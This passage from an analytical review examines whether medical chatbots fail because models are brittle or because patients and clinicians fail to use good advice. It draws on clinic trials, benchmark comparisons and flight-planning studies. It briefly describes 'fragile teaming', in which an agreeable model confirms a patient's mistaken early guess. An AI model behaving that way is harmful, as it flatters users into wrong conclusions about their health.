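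Trained users seem to have failed to act on correct advice here, as in the nephrology trial. But the panel judged the advice from patients' records, which may leave out a fact that made the advice wrong.

### Better notes without better decisions in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues worked with community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker took a history, drafted a care plan and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

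The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were also mixed. The advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. The revised plans didn't detect significantly more of these conditions.

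Abaluck and colleagues separated the steps more fully than the other researchers did. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of them and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Uptake was therefore poor, but following every recommendation wouldn't have helped much either.

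The researchers then gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Missing symptoms therefore can't have been the main problem. More likely, the model gave poor advice for these particular patients, as in the medication reviews from British health records. This is some of the best evidence from real clinics that model competence matters. However, a physician's plan isn't always right, and the physicians could learn things from examining patients that no list of symptoms contains.

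It also weakens the case that the Kenyan officers simply ignored good advice. The Kenyan tool improved officers' notes too, and the panel that approved its alerts never met the patients.

### Chatbots that interview patients before a visit

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history before they see a hospital specialist. PreA then gives the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to go straight to the specialist, and analysed results for 2,069 of them.

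Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own, 3.17 minutes with those who had help from staff and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Help from staff also made no significant difference to the quality of PreA's reports or to how often the reports agreed with the specialist's notes. If patients' lack of skill with chatbots were the main obstacle, this help should have improved the reports. A third of the participants had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan, and 15% had no more than primary schooling, so they weren't a group of practised chatbot users.

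The assistants may not have changed the conversations much, though. Patients in both groups spent about three and a half minutes with PreA and exchanged about nine messages, and the assistants' help included technical support with the app. A nurse who prompted patients for forgotten symptoms might have made more difference. The researchers designed PreA to lead the conversation and use simple language, so the result is weak evidence about a general chatbot that waits for the user to ask the right question.

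The trial also doesn't show whether PreA was accurate. Its diagnoses agreed with those in the specialists' notes 66.7% of the time, and in most of the other cases the specialist hadn't recorded a diagnosis. But the specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes. When the researchers trained a program to distinguish notes written after a PreA report from those written without one, it did no better than chance. Either the specialists ignored PreA's suggestions, or the suggestions matched what they would have done anyway.

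Google's AMIE is a similar system built on Gemini 2.5 models. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the visit, summarised its understanding for the patient to correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out the final diagnoses from the medical records of the 98 patients who had completed both the chat and the visit.

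That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was AMIE's first suggestion for 56% of patients, among its first three for 75% and among its first seven for 90%. AMIE had no access to medical records or a physical examination. So a chatbot that leads the interview can get enough information from many real patients to list the right condition, as the Fitbit study also suggested. The patients' mostly lay wording evidently wasn't a serious obstacle.

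Results may well be worse elsewhere. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. A doctor watched every conversation live, and the patients knew it. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. In most cases where the doctor at the visit returned a survey, that doctor had read AMIE's suggestions beforehand, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against. The study also had no comparison group.

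AMIE's internal records are more revealing than its overall score because they contain its list of suspected conditions after every message. When the final list was right, it had usually been fairly accurate from the first exchange and improved as the conversation went on. In the other cases, further questions didn't improve the list, but AMIE still became more confident. It may have settled on the wrong conditions early and asked questions that fit them, which would be a failure of the model. Or those conditions may have been impossible to identify without an examination.

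### Why patient outcomes rarely reveal the cause

Health outcomes are a poor guide to where these systems fail, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician decides. In Kenya, about 98% of patients had no treatment failure, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but nothing smaller. Later calculations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events such as hospital admission and death.

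Even a very large trial might not distinguish between the two explanations, because either problem can lead to the same patient outcomes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients fail treatment and that good advice could prevent ten of those failures. If a model gives the right advice in nine of the ten cases but clinicians follow it in only two, 18 patients still fail. If a worse model gives the right advice in two cases and clinicians always follow it, 18 patients again fail. The first system needs clinicians to follow its advice more often, while the second needs a better model.

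Clinicians also make results harder to interpret because they correct errors. A brittle model looks safe if they reject its bad advice, while even a good model looks useless if they would have made the right decision anyway. Most real systems also change several steps at once. PreA collected the history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and gave specialists a written report, while specialists in the control group received only the patient's age and sex. Any of these changes could have produced the shorter visits.

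### What a clinic would need to record

To find out where correct answers get lost, a clinic would have to keep more than the final diagnosis and what happened to the patient:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, with the versions of the model and its instructions | Which facts reached the model, and what it asked |
| A second history, taken by a clinician who hasn't seen the chat | Which facts were missing or wrong |
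| The user's own judgement before any advice | Whether the model changed the user's mind, for better or worse |
| The advice exactly as the user saw it | Whether the right answer was there, and how easy it was to find |
| The decision afterwards, with a reason for rejecting advice | Whether the user noticed, believed and acted on it |
| Test results or a later diagnosis | Whether the advice and the decision were right |

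The second history is the most expensive item to collect, but a clinic could collect it for only a random sample of patients. Researchers could then add the missing facts to the model's input and run it again. The same test could separate the effects of missing facts from those of awkward wording in the Oxford conversations.

No study has yet kept all of these records for a chatbot that patients use on their own. The Nigerian study comes closest, with plans from before and after the advice, a separate examination and laboratory tests, but its users were health workers. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release what officers typed, what the tool replied and the patients' outcomes for 2,000 Kenyan visits. Those records should show how often good advice went unused, but they can't show symptoms the patient never mentioned or the officer never wrote down.

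## What each explanation implies for claims of general robustness

Engineers built older decision aids for a limited set of situations, and the aids could fail badly outside them. General-purpose language models learn from text on almost every subject, so they might cope better with cases that no designer planned for. The claim of general robustness is that this broad training protects the models from the sharp failures of the older aids.

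In medicine, the claim has three versions, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as support for another:

| Version | What it asserts | Tests that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust knowledge | The model knows the medicine across the whole field | Exams, vignettes, clinicians' questions |
| Robust reasoning | The model copes with vague, incomplete or misleading input | Altered questions, shortened messages, patients' own wording, simulated interviews |
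| Robust results | The person using the model ends up with the right answer | Trials that record users' final decisions |

If chatbots do worse with patients than on written cases because the models are brittle, the models lack robust reasoning. If the cause is interaction failure, the models may well reason robustly, but their users don't get the benefit. Under either explanation, the models in the Oxford trial did not produce robust results, since their users were worse at naming conditions than people without a chatbot.

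### General models against specialised clinical tools

The best evidence for robust knowledge comes from *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), published in Nature Medicine. It compares three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The tests used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench and 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a New York hospital system's own version of GPT during routine work. Twelve physicians scored the answers to the hospital questions from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had produced each answer.

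The general models did best on all three tests. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, a column by the oncologist Ido Wolf.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Hospital questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
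| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The paper's reviewers raised several objections. OpenAI created HealthBench, and an OpenAI model scored highest on it. Another OpenAI model was the only grader in the original version of the study. The researchers replaced it with a panel of three models, but these were the same three general models they were testing. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions may have been in the general models' training data. The researchers also had to query the clinical tools by hand through a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may have affected the answers.

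The hospital questions avoid the problems of public test material and automated grading, and one reviewer wanted the physicians' scores to be the main evidence. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Their scores were usually within a point of each other, but agreement was only 0.10–0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

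Part of the general models' lead may reflect clarity and fewer refusals rather than knowledge. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities the physicians rated, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models refused 1–3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. Refusing can also be the right response when a question lacks necessary facts.

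The choice of questions may also have helped the general models, because clinicians had already chosen to ask a general chatbot these questions. In Spichak (2026), *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the physician Adam Rodman describes using OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for tricky cases. However, one of the reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. Spichak also reports a later preprint that favours OpenEvidence, although the company helped to collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

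Even if the general models do know more medicine, the comparison provides little evidence about sharp failures. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also built on language models, as a reviewer pointed out, so the study didn't compare broad models with older, narrow automation. A higher average score also doesn't show how much a model's performance drops when the input gets worse.

The study also included no laypeople. Wolf argues that breadth is an advantage in itself, and mentions an 88-year-old mother who uses the same chatbot for cheesecake recipes and medical problems. The study didn't measure robust results, so it can't show whether she ends up with the right answer.

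### Judging the person and the machine together

Many human factors researchers would object to judging the model alone. *Cognitive Engineering*, a reference article, treats the basic unit of analysis as a system of human and machine agents working together. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) applies this idea to AI, for example to a driver who shares control with software. On this view, each side changes what the other does, because the user decides what input the machine receives and the machine's output affects what the user looks at next.

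In their 1997 paper on flight planning, Smith, McCoy and Layton call the user's final decision the "safety valve" for a brittle system and question how well it works. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes in detail the half of the experiment that involved pilots.

Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted flights around bad weather, each using one of three versions of a planning tool. In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had to get past scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged, although a western route was better.

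| Version | What the computer did | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Calculated fuel, time and altitude for routes the pilot drew | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | Also found a route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | Also suggested a route at the start | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

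Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion worked out at least one alternative. Several plotted the western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

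An easier case shows more clearly how the tool changed the pilots' reasoning. Pilots who had to draw their own route zoomed in on the point where it turned past a storm and could see how close it came. Six of the ten chose a more cautious path. With the other two versions, 18 of the 20 pilots took the computer's route, mostly after viewing it on a national map where the problem was less obvious. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots who drew their own routes were more cautious because their version of the tool made them look at how close the route came to the storm, not because they were more suspicious by nature.

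The difference between one and four pilots out of ten could easily be due to chance, and the one pilot in the sketching group who chose the bad route did so without any suggestion. The result from the easier case is much firmer, but the computer's route was acceptable in that case. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a suggestion changes how experts examine a problem than that it leads them to a bad decision.

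The suggestions also helped in some cases. When the winds favoured going north around a storm, four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. None of the pilots with automatic suggestions went south. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder similarly summarise the 1997 results in *Weasel*, saying that the tool improved average performance but made some users perform worse when its advice was poor. The harm seemed smaller when people explored the problem before they saw the computer's answer.

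A chatbot makes a mistake similar to the flight planner's if it accepts a patient's guess of food poisoning as settled. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) describes how this can become "fragile teaming", in which a person starts with an early impression and an agreeable model strengthens it. A patient whose guess has just been confirmed has less reason to mention diabetes. The pilots could check the advice against their own expertise and a weather map, but most patients have nothing comparable.

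### Whether interaction failure is a form of brittleness

If we treat the user and the chatbot as one unit, interaction failure is a form of brittleness, because the pair does well only when the user happens to supply the right facts and understands the reply. Real patients often leave things out, so a product that can't cope with this isn't robust in the sense that matters to them, even if the model could have given the right answer when fully informed.

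The main objection is that this merges faults that need different fixes. Suppose someone with ketoacidosis consults a chatbot and stays at home. The model may have failed to recognise the condition from the words "sugar problem" and "breathing kinda weird", in which case it needs better training. It may never have asked about diabetes, which a change in its instructions might fix. Or it may have recommended hospital below a long list of home remedies that the patient didn't finish reading, in which case the developer should change the layout. Someone who knows only that the pair was brittle can't choose between these fixes.

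The term "brittleness" also fits the Oxford trial badly, because Woods uses it to mean a sudden collapse in performance. If a person and a chatbot together do as badly on ordinary cases as the pairs in the trial did, their performance isn't high enough to collapse.

But evaluators can judge the pair as a unit and still examine its parts. Layton and colleagues proposed separate remedies for the faults they found, such as showing the best route on each side of a storm or warning when a route runs close to developing weather. More recently, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, linked inappropriate reliance on AI to systems that give a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the user's decision process. It makes sense to use the pair's results to decide whether a product works, and the separate steps to decide what to repair.

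### Who is responsible for taking the history

A failure is hardest to classify when the model doesn't ask a decisive question. If a vomiting patient's diabetes never comes up, one could blame the patient for not mentioning it, the model for not asking, or the company for how it set up the chatbot.

Teaching the public to write better messages, as Flashman proposes, would help people report facts they can recognise as important. It would help less with a fact like a missed insulin dose, because someone who already knew that it could explain the vomiting would hardly need the chatbot's diagnosis.

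Hua and colleagues regard history-taking as part of clinical competence, so a high score on ready-made cases can't establish that a model is competent. On this view, a model that can explain ketoacidosis in full but omits diabetes from its questions to a patient has a gap in its clinical ability, just as a doctor would.

The opposing view is that answering straight away is only a default setting. The gain from interviewing in the Fitbit study supports this view, and an experiment by Hua and colleagues partly supports it. They gave three models four cases, with and without a short instruction to ask the questions most likely to affect urgency before giving advice. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice without the instruction, and none did with it.

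However, the instruction didn't reliably get the models to ask the right question. In a second test, a simulated patient revealed clinical facts only when the model asked for them. The patient's diabetes came up before a scripted message revealed it in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In a case of calf pain that might have been a blood clot, though, the patient's recent long car ride came up in all six conversations.

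Missing the diabetes looks like a gap in competence, but the wording of the instruction may have contributed. The researchers' summary of the instruction lists age, location, severity, timing, how the symptoms are changing and danger signs, but not existing illnesses or medicines, which the standard questions in the Fitbit study covered. A model that followed the list closely could have missed the diabetes. A competent doctor would ask about it without being told, but six conversations are too few to show that a better instruction wouldn't work.

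The models' behaviour also depended on how alarming the first message sounded. When the patient wrote only "chest hurt", all three models asked questions and listed warning signs even without the instruction. They evidently could interview a patient, but they didn't do it properly when the complaint sounded harmless. That is a weakness in robust reasoning, because questions matter most when a patient wrongly expects something minor.

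Each view is probably right about a different skill. Asking before advising seems to be largely a default that developers can change with instructions, although Hua and colleagues call such instructions stopgaps, partly because their effects may change when a company updates the model. Choosing the decisive question may require better clinical judgement.

Either way, much of the responsibility falls on the company, which controls the model's training, its instructions, and where questions appear in a reply. When Hua and colleagues tried the vomiting message in the consumer version of ChatGPT in July 2026, it did ask about major medical conditions, but only at the end of a long reply about food poisoning and home care, so a patient who stopped reading early would have missed the question.

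### What to fix and what to test

The explanations lead to different priorities for developers and regulators:

| | If brittleness is the cause | If interaction failure is the cause | If the pair is the unit to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to fix | Training, so that the model copes with poor input | Which questions the model asks and how it presents its advice | Whichever step fails, including the point at which advice appears |
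| What regulators should test | The model, on complete and degraded versions of the same cases | The product, with lay users and a record of their decisions | The product with lay users, including cases where its advice is wrong |
| Would stronger models alone close the gap? | They should narrow it | Only if they also ask and explain better | Not if users still miss good advice or accept bad advice |

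Hua and colleagues want tests to start with messages that patients might really send, including misspellings, wrong guesses and risky plans. Evaluators should test every model with both fixed scripts, which supply the same facts to each model, and simulated patients, who reveal facts only when asked. They should score the model's questions, its judgement of urgency and its self-care advice separately, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. They should also report the exact model, interface, date and instructions. Finally, they should let the model answer as it would to a patient, because making it choose a lettered option can change its apparent judgement.

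These tests would cover robust reasoning, but they assess only the model's reply. A regulator assessing a claim of robust results would also need to test the chatbot with lay users, because users can miss or reject a correct reply. In the flight-planning experiment, the designers deliberately included a case they knew the computer would get wrong. Regulators could do the same with written cases, where nobody would come to harm, to see how often people notice bad advice.

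Stronger models should give fewer wrong answers, but at the Oxford trial's rate of uptake, users would still miss at least half of the correct answers. A better model might also make users less careful, though this wouldn't necessarily cancel the benefit. For example, if a model is wrong in 20% of cases and users catch half of its errors, they accept a wrong answer in 10% of cases. A model that is wrong in 8% of cases would be safer even if users caught none of its errors.

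More medical knowledge also does little to answer questions that depend on the patient's surroundings. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients who practised dressing a wound with help from a voice assistant operated by a researcher. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 41.9% depended on something outside the written procedure, such as what the patient was holding or had already done (for example, "Is this the tape?").

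The researchers later put the patients' questions to seven language models. When they added the full procedure and a clinical handout, the average error rate fell from 68% to 55%, and the best model got 39% wrong. Six of the seven also became more likely to introduce a later step before the patient had confirmed finishing the current one. In a further test on six current models, explicit instructions to avoid these mistakes reduced but didn't eliminate them.

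Dressing a wound is a different task from diagnosis. None of the models could see the patient, so a camera might help with some of these questions. Without one, even a model with perfect medical knowledge can't tell whether the patient is holding the tape, though it could ask the patient to read out the label.
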